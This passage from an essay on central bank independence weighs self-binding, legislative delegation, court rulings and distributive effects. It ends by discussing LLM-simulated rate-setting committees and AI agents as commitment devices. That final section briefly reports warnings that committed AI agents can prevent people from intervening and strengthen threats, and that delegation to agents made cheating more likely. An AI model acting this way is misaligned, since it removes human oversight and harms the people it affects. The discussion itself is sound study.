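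Acemoglu and colleagues found that reform did not lower inflation in countries with strong restraints on their politicians, which fits this explanation. Many of those countries reformed anyway, some because joining the euro required it. But a government can also copy because it has learned something, for instance from the Bundesbank's record. A government that was learning would be most interested in independence when its own inflation was high, whereas one following fashion would adopt it regardless. New Zealand had suffered years of high inflation before its 1989 reform, but inflation was already low when Britain reformed in 1997.

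Ulysses knew he would be tempted and chose a remedy. If McNamara is right, many countries instead copied their neighbours, and may never have asked whether their own governments faced the temptation that Kydland and Prescott described. That weakens the claim that the public bound itself, but it does not show that anyone bound the public against its will.

### Delegation in the service of the government's own aims

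van ’t Klooster, in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy*, offers a justification that does not depend on self-binding. He starts from the opposite view, which the economist Paul Samuelson put to Congress in 1964. Samuelson held that a truly independent Federal Reserve had no place in American democracy, because elected governments must be able to reverse what experts decide. Van ’t Klooster replies that governments cannot avoid leaving some political choices to unelected officials, and that a ban on doing so would itself limit democracy. An elected government that judged an independent central bank best for the country could not create one.

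In his framework, economic policy belongs to elected governments unless they have a good reason to hand it over. A government must weigh two things:

- **Economic sovereignty**, meaning its power to achieve its own economic aims. It should ask which policies it would lose by making the bank independent, and which of those it would have wanted to pursue.
- **The quality of monetary policy.** It should ask what good policy consists in, and why an independent bank would be better at it.

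There is no formula for this comparison. The government has to make the judgment and defend it to voters, using plausible facts and reasonable moral beliefs. A wish to protect the financial industry's interest in low inflation would not be an acceptable defence.

Since delegation has to serve the government's aims, a new government with different aims can ask for a fresh justification. This seems to threaten the commitment, because any government that wanted lower interest rates might say its aims had changed. But a government that cares more about jobs may still have good reason to keep the bank independent.

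In the earlier example with shocks, society gives output and inflation equal weight and wants output 2 per cent above its natural rate. Suppose a new government gives output twice as much weight as inflation. The table shows the government's expected loss by its own standards. The last column assumes that the government does not want output above the natural rate and so is not tempted to create surprise inflation.

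| The new government's choice | Average inflation | Expected loss | Expected loss without the temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set interest rates itself | 4% | 26.7 | 2.7 |
| Keep a bank that aims at the natural rate and uses the old weights | 0% | 11 | 3 |
| Keep the bank and give it the new weights | 0% | 10.7 | 2.7 |

In the example, caring more about jobs makes the temptation stronger, so this government needs the bank more than its predecessor did. It should change the mandate so that the bank does more about recessions, but leave the bank in charge of interest rates. Without the temptation, the government would do slightly better setting interest rates itself than keeping the bank unchanged, and no worse than if it revised the mandate.

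The conflict is harder to resolve when the new aims go beyond the balance between inflation and jobs. Van ’t Klooster's example is a government that prefers cheap loans for green investment to more mortgages. If the central bank can raise inflation to its target only by encouraging mortgages, that government may prefer that the bank miss the target. He concludes that central banks have taken on so many new tools and goals since the financial crisis of 2007–08 that the old justifications no longer support their independence in its present form. Governments should therefore revise the mandates, take a larger part in some decisions or broaden the banks' expertise.

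His account explains well why delegation can be democratic without a founding moment, but it relies on the elected government to speak for the public. That role is especially difficult to fill in the euro area, where more than twenty governments share one central bank. A new government in one country may have excellent reasons to reopen the arrangement but no power to do so.

### Germany's Constitutional Court in 1993

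Manfred Brunner, a German citizen and former European Commission official, took a complaint of this kind to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. He argued that the Maastricht Treaty would take so much power from the German parliament that his vote in parliamentary elections would lose its substance. The court rejected his complaint on 12 October 1993, which allowed Germany to ratify the treaty.

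The Court agreed that the independence of the European Central Bank affected the principle of democracy, because it put monetary policy almost entirely outside the control of national parliaments. The German constitution protects the core of that principle even against amendment, but the Court held that this exception was permissible. Parliament had amended the constitution in December 1992 to allow the transfer of powers to an independent European Central Bank committed to price stability. German experience and economic research also suggested that such a bank would protect the value of money better than politicians who depended on short-term support. The Court added that this justification could not be extended to other policy areas.

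This reasoning is closer to van ’t Klooster's than to the story of Ulysses. The Court relied on a decision by elected representatives and on the expected quality of the policy, and did not need to find that voters had bound themselves. Such a finding would have been hard to defend, because polls for much of the 1990s showed more Germans against the single currency than for it.

The Bundesbank, whose record the Court had in mind, grew out of a central bank that the Allied occupation authorities imposed in 1948, before West Germany had a parliament. They made it independent of German politicians. The West German parliament kept that independence in the Bundesbank Act of 1957, even though Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had publicly attacked the central bank's policy the year before. Parliament could have changed the Act by an ordinary majority at any time until the euro replaced the mark. An arrangement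 that began without the public's consent can therefore gain it later. By contrast, an elected parliament approved the European Central Bank's independence, but later German parliaments cannot withdraw it by themselves.

### What present publics think

Van 't Klooster writes that independent central banks have often had strong popular support, but he gives no figures. Pollsters usually ask how well a central bank or its leader is doing. In Gallup's surveys, 74 per cent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, in 2001, but only 36 per cent had as much in Jerome Powell in 2023. In the Bank of England's August 2023 survey, the share of people dissatisfied with how it set interest rates was 21 percentage points higher than the share satisfied. In the EU's Eurobarometer surveys, more people in the euro area distrusted the European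 Central Bank than trusted it for several years after the area's debt crisis, though a clear majority still supported the euro.

These answers do not show whether people endorse independence. Someone may think the central bank has done badly and still not want a minister to take over. High ratings would not show it either, because many people do not know who makes the decision. In the Bank of England's surveys, fewer than half of respondents have typically been able to name the Bank without prompting. Morris notes that both main parties in Australia have supported independence for four decades, but she suspects this may partly reflect a lack of debate.

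Referendums are better evidence because voters choose between arrangements and have to live with the result. In 1999 Swiss voters approved a new constitution that describes their central bank as independent. They were voting on the whole constitution, so the result shows only that the bank's independence did not lead a majority to reject it. In 2014 about 77 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to make the bank hold at least a fifth of its assets in gold, which would have considerably restricted its freedom. In 1992 about 51 per cent of French voters approved the Maastricht Treaty, which, like the Swiss constitution, covered much more than the central bank.

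### Could they undo it, and would they choose it again?

Elster's objection makes it unwise to rest the case for independence on who founded the bank. A fairer test is whether the people now bound by the arrangement could end it, and whether they would choose it again if asked.

| Central bank | Who made it independent | Can the people now bound undo it? | Have they chosen it again? |
|---|---|---|---|
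| Bundesbank, before the euro | Allied occupation authorities | Yes, until the euro, by ordinary law | Yes, through parliament in 1957 |
| Bank of England | A newly elected government | Yes, by ordinary law | In effect: the Conservatives first opposed independence, accepted it in 2000 and kept it in office |
| South African Reserve Bank | Negotiators before the first democratic election | Yes, with two-thirds of the National Assembly | Not directly, but the ANC had two-thirds from 2004 to 2009 and left it alone |
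| Swiss National Bank | Lawmakers, later confirmed in the constitution | Yes, by referendum | Partly: voters approved the 1999 constitution and rejected the gold proposal |
| European Central Bank | National governments and parliaments, with referendums in some countries | Only if every EU member state agrees | No common vote |

A legislature's failure to repeal a law is weak evidence that people want it. Voters may not understand the law, or the government may fear that investors will sell its bonds if it interferes. South Africa's ANC may have kept the Reserve Bank independent because it agreed with the policy or because it could not risk frightening lenders. Politicians sometimes try to take back powers they have delegated, which the political scientist Mark Thatcher calls "de-delegation". An attempt that fails in open debate, as the Swiss gold proposal did, is better evidence of consent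 than decades in which nobody raised the subject.

The timing of the question also matters. Ulysses begged his sailors to untie him while the Sirens were singing, and they were right to ignore him. Similarly, people with large mortgages may want lower interest rates this month and still want a central bank that can refuse them. It is more useful to ask whether they want the same arrangement for future wage agreements and loans, because that removes most of the temptation to surprise people who have already committed themselves.

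A country could give its central bank ten-year charters, with parliament or the voters deciding halfway through each term whether to renew. As with Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay, people would have notice of any change, in this case at least five years. Each generation of voters would get several chances to say no. Inflation in the distant future would be a little less certain, but a country with a long record of low inflation could probably accept that.

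## Deciding which choices may be left to unelected experts

A public willing to leave interest rates to officials it cannot vote out might consider leaving other decisions to such officials too. As vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, Alan Blinder defended it by arguing that monetary policy needs expertise and more patience than politicians facing an election tend to have. In *Is Government Too Political?*, a 1997 essay, he recalls that a "nasty little thought" kept bothering him as he said this, because the same is true of taxes.

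Tax reform also needs expert analysis and may impose costs for years before it does any good, yet Congress writes tax law itself. Blinder first wondered whether this undermined the case for an independent Federal Reserve, then decided that the comparison might instead support an independent tax authority. Congress would choose the goals, such as whether to tax income or consumption and how much to redistribute. Appointees with fixed terms would work out the details, either setting them under limited powers of their own or proposing a package that Congress could accept or reject as a whole. Congress had already used the second method to close military bases, which spared its members a fight over each one.

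*Bank on Democracy* draws the opposite conclusion from Blinder's argument. It argues that short-sightedness and special interests affect policy in many areas, but most people would not hand welfare or foreign policy to technocrats, so monetary policy should not get special treatment. Consistency alone cannot settle this dispute, and we also need to know what makes a decision suitable for officials whom voters cannot remove.

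Time inconsistency affects interest rates, but it also affects taxes on savings in Chari's model, so it is not a reason to delegate one and not the other. Blinder suggests asking whether a policy affects most people alike or singles out particular groups, but he admits that singling out groups is a reason both for and against delegation. Lobbying does the most damage where there are clear winners and losers, which favours insulating the decision from politics, but choosing the winners is a value judgment that belongs to elected politicians. *Ducking out of the Storm* suggests that Congress involves itself relatively little in monetary policy for a less principled reason, because the gains and losses do not follow congressional district boundaries.

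### When it helps that voters cannot remove an official

*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) compares a public that decides for itself, a politician who must seek re-election and an official who stays in office whatever happens. The model has two successive decisions, each with a right answer. The public's first guess is more likely right than wrong. Officials know the answer, but some want something other than what is best for the public.

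Suppose the popular choice is right 60 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of officials share the public's aims. The table gives the expected number of right decisions out of two.

| Who decides | Expected right decisions |
|---|---|
| The public, by referendum | 1.2 |
| An official whom voters cannot remove | 1.4 |
| A politician who mainly wants to stay in office, if voters learn nothing before the election | 1.3 |
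| A politician who cares more about the decision than about the job, if voters learn nothing | 1.44 |
| A politician who mainly wants to stay in office, if voters are likely to learn the truth in time | 1.7 |

A politician who mainly wants to stay in office makes the popular choice first, whatever she knows, and does as she likes once there is no further election to win. The public therefore doesn't benefit from her knowledge in the first decision. A politician who cares more about the decision follows her own view, so voters learn from her choice how likely she is to share their aims. That chance rises from 70 to 78 per cent if she makes the popular choice and falls to 61 per cent if she makes the unpopular one, in which case they replace her.

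Elections work best when voters soon find out who was right. In the model, a politician who values staying in office twice as much as getting her way once will choose correctly if voters have a better than even chance of learning the truth before they vote. This condition is hard to meet for interest rates, because inflation responds slowly and voters then have to tell the effects of a bad decision from those of an oil shock. The model therefore offers a case for independent central banks that does not depend on time inconsistency. The same argument applies to tax reform if its effects take as long to appear.

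Learning the right answer may also take work, and a politician who intends to follow the polls has less reason to do it. Maskin and Tirole would therefore leave highly technical decisions to officials whom voters cannot remove. They would do the same where a majority might inflict large losses on a minority. But they would give those officials less discretion than they would give politicians, because a politician's bad choice at least helps voters decide whom to replace.

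They favour politicians for the most important decisions, such as going to war, arguing that a politician will then care more about her legacy than about re-election. Monetary policy is important too, but it is also technical and slow to show results, which favours leaving it to experts. Nixon's dealings with Arthur Burns are a reason to doubt that politicians forget the next election just because a decision is important.

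### Talent, effort and dividing the gains

*Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) assumes that politicians and officials work for different rewards. A politician needs to satisfy enough voters to win, and gains nothing by doing better. An official wants to look as talented as possible to professional peers and future employers. The result of a policy depends on talent, effort and luck, but outsiders see only the result.

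A little extra effort can decide an election when most people could do the job about equally well, so the politician works hard. When talent varies a great deal, effort matters less to the election, but a good result is much stronger evidence of the official's ability. The table shows how much an extra unit of effort is worth to each of them if luck has a standard deviation of 1 and both rewards have a value of 1.

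| Standard deviation of talent | Politician | Official |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.80 |

Technical work therefore suits officials, provided that their peers can judge it. Whether officials should also divide benefits among voters depends on the orders they are given and whether they obey them. A politician who needs two of three votes can give those two voters half a cake each and the third nothing. A smaller cake is then enough to win, so the politician can put less effort into making it. An official ordered to give each voter a third has no such reason to slacken. Voters who did not yet know whether they would be in the majority would prefer this official, as long as the order was clear and the official obeyed it. If the official could divide the cake in any way, cautious voters might prefer the politician, who has to look after at least two of them.

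In India, an independent Finance Commission distributes revenue among the states by set criteria, and a Planning Commission that included politicians did a similar job. Stuti Khemani, whose work Alesina and Tabellini cite, found that the Finance Commission's transfers matched the stated goals of fairness more closely.

Politicians in the model still refuse to give up control of redistribution, because it helps them build a winning coalition. This answers Blinder's question about taxes in one sense, by explaining why Congress keeps control of tax policy, but it does not show that Congress should keep it.

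*Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2003), an earlier and longer version of the work, contains a better defence of Congress. An official may build an excellent highway, but nobody can write down in advance how to compensate everyone it harms. A politician who needs those people's support has a reason to find a bargain. Lobbying is a reason to prefer officials, because where the courts work well, an interest group must risk an illegal bribe to influence an official but can legally contribute to a politician's campaign. The sequel, *Bureaucrats or politicians?* (2008), also favours politicians where society's preferences are uncertain and flexibility is valuable, and officials where politicians would be short-sighted or break their promises.

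Tax policy thus has some features that suit politicians and others that suit experts. Blinder proposes that Congress set the goals and experts work out the details, but this would work only if Congress could state its goals precisely. Congress can tell a central bank to aim for 2 per cent inflation, but no comparable number defines a fair tax code.

### Tucker's conditions for delegation

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks economists assume too readily that the government means well, when constitutions also have to guard against governments that do not. In a 2020 article for the Cato Institute, he argues that a government that can print money can avoid asking the legislature for taxes, so the elected executive is the last body that should control money creation. On this view, central bank independence protects the legislature's power over taxation.

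This explains why ministers should not set interest rates, but not which other decisions may go to independent officials. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Tucker sets out conditions that a policy should meet before a legislature insulates it from day-to-day politics. The table applies them to interest rates.

| Condition | How well interest-rate policy meets it |
|---|---|
| The legislature can specify the goal | Well in Britain, where the target is a number; less well in the United States, where the law names several goals and ranks none |
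| Society's preferences are reasonably stable, and failure would be costly | Mostly: few people want high inflation, but they disagree about how much unemployment to accept in fighting it |
| The government has real difficulty committing itself to a policy | Disputed for a government that wants more jobs, stronger for one that has large debts or faces an election |
| The instruments work, and outside experts can judge the agency | Fairly well |
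| The agency does not have to make big choices about distribution or values | Disputed |
| The legislature can oversee both the agency and the law that governs it | Well in Canada, poorly in the euro area, where the European Parliament cannot change the treaty |
| Society gives officials enough esteem to keep them to their mandate | Probably, at least among economists and investors |

Tucker includes esteem because a mandate works only if officials care more about their reputation for carrying it out than about popularity, their next job or their own view of the public good. He takes this idea partly from Alesina and Tabellini.

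For the same reason, Tucker wants legislators to understand what they have delegated. Most could explain to a voter why low inflation is useful, but few could explain the equilibrium real interest rate, the estimate on which most interest-rate formulas depend. He would therefore put the target in the law and leave the formula out, although he wants the central bank to compare its decisions with such formulas and explain any differences.

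Taxes fail Tucker's test because most tax decisions are about who should pay. Critics of central banks say interest rates fail it for a similar reason.

### Jobs, debts and central bankers' careers

Joseph Stiglitz argued in his 1998 lecture *Central Banking in a Democratic Society* that decisions about interest rates involve trade-offs and therefore values. The Bank of England faced such a choice after Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016. The pound had fallen, and inflation was going to exceed the target. The Bank accepted this, and its governor, Mark Carney, said doing otherwise would have raised unemployment by 250,000. The Bundesbank made the opposite choice after German reunification and, according to van 't Klooster, caused a deep recession.

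Interest rates also move money between debtors and creditors. Stiglitz concluded that technicians alone should not make such choices, and that a country with an independent central bank should at least give workers and other groups a voice in running it.

Defenders can reply with Friedman's argument that higher inflation does not create lasting jobs. That is a good reply to someone who wants permanently higher inflation, but it does not settle what to do after a shock. A legislature that sets a target of 2 per cent has not said how many jobs it would give up to return inflation to that target in one year instead of two. In the models, the weight on output represents this trade-off, and legislatures almost never specify it.

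Central bankers therefore have to choose that weight themselves, and they may choose differently. The political scientist Christopher Adolph tested this in *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (2013), using career data from dozens of central banks. He found that people with backgrounds in private finance tended to choose lower inflation than those who had made their careers in government. Ulrike Malmendier, Stefan Nagel and Zhen Yan later found that the inflation Federal Reserve policymakers had lived through helped predict their votes.

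The earlier example with shocks shows how much this could matter. Suppose five members of a nine-person committee give output a weight of 0.3 and four give it 0.6. The majority produces average inflation of 0.6 per cent. If one of the five retires and the successor gives output a weight of 0.6, average inflation doubles to 1.2 per cent, even though the public's goals have not changed. Output after a bad shock then falls 1.25 per cent below its natural rate instead of about 1.5.

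Adolph's findings may partly reflect whom governments choose to appoint. A government that wants low inflation can appoint a banker, and Adolph shows that parties do use appointments to influence policy. To that extent, voters keep some control. His results are more troubling if central bankers vote with a future job in finance in mind. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, officials serve the public by trying to impress future employers, but this works only if those employers value what the public wants.

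### What central banks took on after 2008

Until the financial crisis, a central banker could answer many of these objections by pointing out that the bank had one main instrument, which it used on the whole economy. By the end of 2008 the Federal Reserve had cut its interest rate almost to zero and needed another way to support spending. It created money to buy government bonds and mortgage securities, which raised their prices and lowered long-term interest rates. The Federal Reserve's assets grew from about 0.9 trillion dollars in 2007 to around 9 trillion in 2022. The European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan also bought huge amounts of bonds, and the Bank of Japan bought shares as well.

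Central banks also decided which firms to save. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Governments then gave several central banks more responsibility for preventing crises. The European Central Bank began supervising the euro area's largest banks in 2014.

The Bank of England began to favour companies with better climate records when buying corporate bonds in 2021, after the Chancellor had changed its remit to mention the move to net zero emissions. The European Central Bank took a similar step in 2022, relying on its own reading of the treaty that governs it. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in 2023 that using the Fed's tools for climate goals would be inappropriate without explicit legislation.

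The argument about surprise inflation applies much better to how much money a central bank creates than to whose bonds it buys. A central bank cannot tell from its inflation target whether to help a car maker or a low-cost airline borrow more cheaply, and van 't Klooster notes that the European Central Bank has financed both. Buying bonds in proportion to the market would not be neutral, because it helps the companies that already borrow most, including large polluters.

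Bank rescues involve a commitment problem. Bankers take more risks if they expect a rescue, just as people build on a flood plain if they expect levees. But in a crisis, an independent central bank has the same reason as a finance minister to break a promise not to rescue banks, since a collapse would do enormous harm. Independence helps only if the central bank cares more than the minister about discouraging future risk-taking, and the public has no number for "financial stability" by which to judge the central bank.

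Tucker accepts that a central bank must lend in a panic and have some part in regulating banks. But in his Cato Institute article he says it should not lend to firms it knows to be fundamentally insolvent, should keep its holdings as small and simple as its task allows, and should stay out of matters its mandate does not require it to handle. He would have the law settle any major effects on distribution, so that officials do not have to.

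### Who gained from asset purchases

Asset purchases make that last principle hard to follow, because economists disagree about who gains. The Bank of England estimated in 2012 that its purchases had raised household wealth outside pensions by just over £600 billion, or about £10,000 a person if shared equally. But the richest 5 per cent of households held 40 per cent of those assets.

A 2018 study by Philip Bunn, Alice Pugh and Chris Yeates, economists at the Bank, covered interest-rate cuts as well as asset purchases. It estimated the average gain in wealth at around £3,000 for the poorest tenth of households and £350,000 for the richest tenth, but found little effect on standard measures of inequality. Both findings can be true. If a household with £10,000 and another with £1 million each gain 10 per cent, their shares of total wealth stay the same while the gap between them grows by £99,000.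 A voter might reasonably care about that gap, which the standard measures don't capture.

Findings on income inequality conflict more directly. Michele Lenza and Jiri Slacalek found that asset purchases in the euro area reduced it because many of the people who found work as a result came from poorer households. Ayako Saiki and Jon Frost found that similar policies in Japan increased it, mainly by raising income from assets.

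Research on ordinary interest-rate changes is no more consistent. Olivier Coibion and colleagues found that tighter policy increased inequality in the United States. Asger Lau Andersen and colleagues found that looser policy increased it in Denmark, because people with high incomes gained more from cheaper debt and higher asset prices. Both studies may be right, since the countries differ in who owns shares and houses and in how people borrow.

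All these studies have to estimate what would have happened without the policy. If asset purchases prevented a depression, many poor households gained far more than a comparison of house prices and savings would suggest. I would not conclude that the purchases were a gift to the rich, but the evidence does show that they distribute very large sums and that a central bank cannot assume the effects will be small or will even out.

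### The German court's judgment of 2020

In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court tried to make the European Central Bank (ECB) take such effects into account. The case concerned about 2.1 trillion euros of government bonds that the ECB and the euro area's national central banks had bought since 2015 to raise inflation towards the ECB's target. The EU's Court of Justice had approved the programme in 2018. The German judges held, by seven votes to one, that this approval was too poorly reasoned to bind them.

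They objected that the European Central Bank had not shown that it weighed the programme's benefits for inflation against its side effects, including those on savers, house prices, pensions and companies that cheap credit kept in business. Unless the ECB showed within three months that the programme was proportionate, the Bundesbank would have to stop taking part. They did not find that the programme illegally financed governments.

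The European Central Bank was subject to the EU's court and did not accept that a national court could give it orders. It still let the Bundesbank pass internal documents to the German government and parliament. In July 2020 the parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. The Constitutional Court refused in 2021 to take the matter further.

The judgment made the bank explain itself to legislators, which Monnet would also like to see, but it changed little about the policy. It also shows why courts have trouble enforcing a mandate. Judges can check whether officials considered house prices, but they have no good way to decide how much house prices may rise for the sake of a little more inflation. And if the highest court of each euro country could withdraw that country's central bank from a common programme, the bank's promises would depend on all of those courts.

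### Narrower mandates and partial independence

One response is to give central banks less to do. Kevin Warsh argued in 2025, before he became chair of the Federal Reserve, that it had weakened its own case for independence by acting outside its remit. A narrower mandate would be easier to check and would leave fewer political choices to officials. But in a deep recession, once interest rates are near zero, a central bank that may not buy bonds can do little more to help, and the country has to rely on a legislature to spend more or cut taxes in time.

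Legislatures can instead keep the distributive choices for themselves. Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has needed the Treasury Secretary's approval for emergency lending programmes, and it may no longer design one to rescue a single firm. In March 2020 Congress set aside up to $454 billion to absorb losses on such programmes, giving elected politicians a direct say in how much public money to risk. In Britain, the Chancellor authorised the maximum size of the Bank of England's asset purchases and promised to cover any losses. The Treasury received more than £120 billion in profits up to 2022, then had to pay the Bank tens of billions of pounds as interest rates rose.

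These arrangements treat independence as a matter of degree. A central bank can have almost complete freedom over one decision and very little over another, depending on how well each meets the conditions for delegation. A reasonable division might look like this:

| Decision | Who might make it |
|---|---|
| Short-term interest rate | The central bank alone |
| When and how fast to buy government bonds | The central bank, up to a limit set by the legislature |
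| Which kinds of private bonds it may buy | The legislature, in advance |
| Emergency loans to banks that are short of cash but solvent | The central bank, under published rules |
| Rescue of an insolvent firm | The finance minister, with money from the legislature |
| Whether to favour green investment | The legislature |

The boundaries would cause problems. In a panic, nobody can be sure which banks are solvent, and officials may have to decide before markets open on Monday. A minister who controls bond purchases could also refuse them until the central bank cut interest rates. Legislatures can reduce that risk by setting the limits for several years at a time, as Canada does with its inflation target, and by requiring any emergency change to be public.

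## Applying the commitment argument to an AI agent

A government that cannot keep its own promises about inflation might hand interest rates to an AI system instead of a committee. The officials in Kydland and Prescott's model had no elections to win or next jobs to consider, and they still produced too much inflation. An AI system would also lack those motives, but if it were told to pick the best policy at each meeting, it would do the same. Delegation would make the promise more believable only if the system's objective differed from the government's in a way that helped keep inflation down, people knew this, and nobody could quietly change the objective.

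### Simulated rate-setting committees

No central bank is known to let an AI system set its interest rate, but researchers have used large language models to simulate the Federal Open Market Committee, the Federal Reserve's rate-setting body.

In *MiniFed*, Seok, Wen and colleagues (2024) recreated the committee's eight meetings of 2018 with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They gave each AI agent the biography and known views of a real participant. An economist agent read the staff's analysis and drafted three options without seeing the real staff's options. The voting agents formed private views, presented them, debated and voted. Their decisions matched the real ones at six of the eight meetings, but they raised rates in January, when the Federal Reserve did not, and missed its September increase.

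*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used the larger GPT-4o and only three voting agents, each representing a type of policymaker. Its best version predicted the exact rate change at 15 of 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024. However, another agent supplied the prices of interest-rate futures, which already reflected traders' expectations, so part of that accuracy came from the traders' own forecasts.

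*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) also uses GPT-4o and simulates all twelve voters. The agents receive the economic data available at the time, news, and the real members' speeches. They first discuss the economy without naming a rate, and then say which rate they favour. The chair proposes a rate, and if most members vote against it, the committee adopts the median of their preferred rates. Over 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026, the average error was 0.083 percentage points.

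| Simulation | Right direction | Score for always predicting no change | Meetings after October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seok and colleagues | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0 |
| Hou and colleagues | 16 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 10 |
| Kazinnik and Sinclair | 198 of 218 | 144 of 218 | 22 |

The last column matters because GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023 and may include reports of every earlier decision. Hou and colleagues argue that their agents reason from the data they receive and do not rely on memory, but they did not test this directly. Kazinnik and Sinclair tested GPT-4o's memory by asking it, without any economic data, what the Federal Reserve had decided, and it was right about 97.2 per cent of the meetings. Yet their simulation was almost as accurate after the cutoff (average error 0.091 points) as before it (0.082), and nine of its ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcomes GPT-4o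 had recalled correctly. This is good evidence that the agents were not just repeating remembered decisions.

The test was still easier than the real job, because Kazinnik and Sinclair reset the simulation to the actual interest rate before each meeting, so its mistakes never built up. Holm-Hadulla (2026), in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, notes that an earlier version was much less accurate when tested without this reset. Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded forecasts of a cut in April 2026 and an increase in June, but the Federal Reserve left rates alone both times. A corrected version gets both meetings right, but only in retrospect. In July 2026 they began publishing forecasts with a verifiable date, which gives them four real tests by the end of the year.

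The simulated committee's errors for 2022 are the most relevant to commitment. With inflation very high, the Federal Reserve raised its rate by 0.75 percentage points at each of four meetings that year. The simulated committee's predictions imply increases of only 0.2 to 0.4 points. It also understated some large cuts, so it was probably too cautious about large moves in general rather than soft on inflation. Even so, it would not have given a government an agent tougher on inflation than its own central bank.

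Blockworks' *SimFOMC*, an item in a cryptocurrency newsletter, uses this research to argue for an all-AI committee. It reasons that a model able to predict what people will write, say and do can do their jobs. But even a perfect copy of the committee would not strengthen commitment, because it would make the same choices, including any that officials made because they were tempted to create jobs. If Blinder is right that officials are not tempted, the country already has the commitment it needs.

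### Which tasks can go to AI

In *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker*, the economist Jon Danielsson ranks a central bank's tasks by how well they suit AI. He expects AI to do better than people at tasks with clear goals, fixed rules and plenty of data, such as running the payment system. Economic forecasting and routine advice on interest rates fall in the middle. Financial crises and rapidly rising inflation, which a central banker may face once in a career, suit AI least. He argues that people have the advantage in these cases because they may have to decide what the goal is while information is scarce and experts disagree.

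Danielsson (2024), in *When AI becomes a central banker and supervisor*, turns this into six tests. Four of them appear below, applied to some of his examples. The other two are whether one authority can decide alone and whether anyone can say who was responsible for a mistake.

| Task | Data | Do the rules change? | Objective | Harm from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising individual banks, routine forecasting | Ample | Hardly | Mostly clear | Moderate |
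| Dealing with a small failed bank | Limited | Partly | Clear | Moderate |
| Dealing with a large failed bank or market turmoil | Rare | Completely | Complex | Severe |
| Dealing with a global financial crisis | Very rare or none | Completely | Complex and conflicting | Very severe |

Danielsson would rely on people when inflation is rising fast. This is a problem for anyone who wants AI for the sake of commitment, because that is when a promise of low inflation is most valuable.

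He also wrote in 2023 that no existing or foreseeable AI could reach decisions as a group of people with different views does. That claim now looks too strong, because Kazinnik and Sinclair's agents debate, revise their views and vote. But their discussion produced agreement without making them more accurate. When Kazinnik and Sinclair removed it and combined the agents' first opinions, the average error fell slightly, from 0.083 to 0.080 points. All twelve agents also run on the same model, so they may well share its mistakes about the economy despite their different biographies.

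### Commitment or skill

Most arguments for delegating to AI are about skill. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo 2025) compares AI systems with government agencies, which know more than the legislatures that created them but may drift from their original goals. Superior knowledge is a good reason to use a system, but not a reason to make it hard to overrule. A hospital can use software that reads X-rays well and replace it when something better is available. It doesn't need to commit to the software, because what patients expect the software to find doesn't affect their lungs.

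Bank rescues, by contrast, involve the same commitment problem as the levees. A system told to keep the public's losses low would rescue any bank whose collapse would cost more than saving it, and greater skill would make the commitment problem worse. If bankers could reliably predict the system's decisions, they would no longer face even the risk that a minister might mistakenly let their banks fail.

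An AI agent could also help with commitment by carrying out a promise too complicated for an ordinary contract. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents might serve as commitment devices because they can act on complex conditions. In the earlier example with shocks, the best rule let inflation vary with the shock, but outsiders would have had trouble checking that officials were following it. If the rule were a fixed program, anyone with a copy and the same data could run it and compare the result with the announced rate. This is an inference from the theory. No central bank has tried it, and it would work only for shocks that appear in the data. *Multi-Agent Risks* also warns that this power to commit can prevent people from stepping in when the stakes are high, and can make threats and extortion more effective.

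*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people delegated to simple programmed agents. In some, group members had to reach a common target or risk losing money. Groups succeeded more often when each member chose or programmed an agent beforehand, which the review attributes partly to players being unable to react in anger or disappointment halfway through. In another experiment, people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent than in person.

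These results support the idea that delegation can hold people to a plan. But much of the benefit seems to have come from deciding early and not changing the decision, which people could also achieve by sealing their choices in an envelope. Players who could revise their programs between games still aimed for the target, so the commitment may not have to be irrevocable. Most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves, perhaps because the gains were very unequal. Other experiments in the review found that delegation made cheating more likely, particularly when people could get an agent to cheat without explicitly telling it to.

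### Giving the agent a different objective

A government looking for Rogoff's conservative central banker has to guess from speeches and careers how much weight each candidate puts on output. It could in principle specify that weight for an AI agent and test the agent on thousands of simulated recessions before appointing it.

Researchers already do something like this on a small scale. In *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025) assigned beliefs to seven agents, ranging from strongly in favour of fighting inflation to strongly in favour of easier money, with three neutral. In an imaginary economy with rising unemployment and stubborn inflation, Kazinnik and Sinclair replaced four of their twelve simulated members. The interest rate ended the year at 4.06 per cent when the replacements were known for fighting inflation,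 and at 2.38 per cent when they were known for worrying about jobs.

By contrast, in their test on the inflation of 2021–22, telling the committee to care only about inflation raised its rate by about 0.06 points per meeting. They conclude that appointments matter far more than the mandate. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the effect of new members built up over four meetings, but the two sets of newcomers already differed by 0.37 points at the first. So an instruction to fight inflation may have less effect than its author expects if it conflicts with the rest of the agent's description. Whoever writes that description has much of the power that governments now exercise through appointments.

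People also have to understand the agent's preferences, and they may not. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make choices involving risk, waiting for money, generosity and strategy. They then asked the same people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and paid a bonus for predictions close to its average choice. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to expect the AI to choose as they had. People with more AI experience did not predict better.

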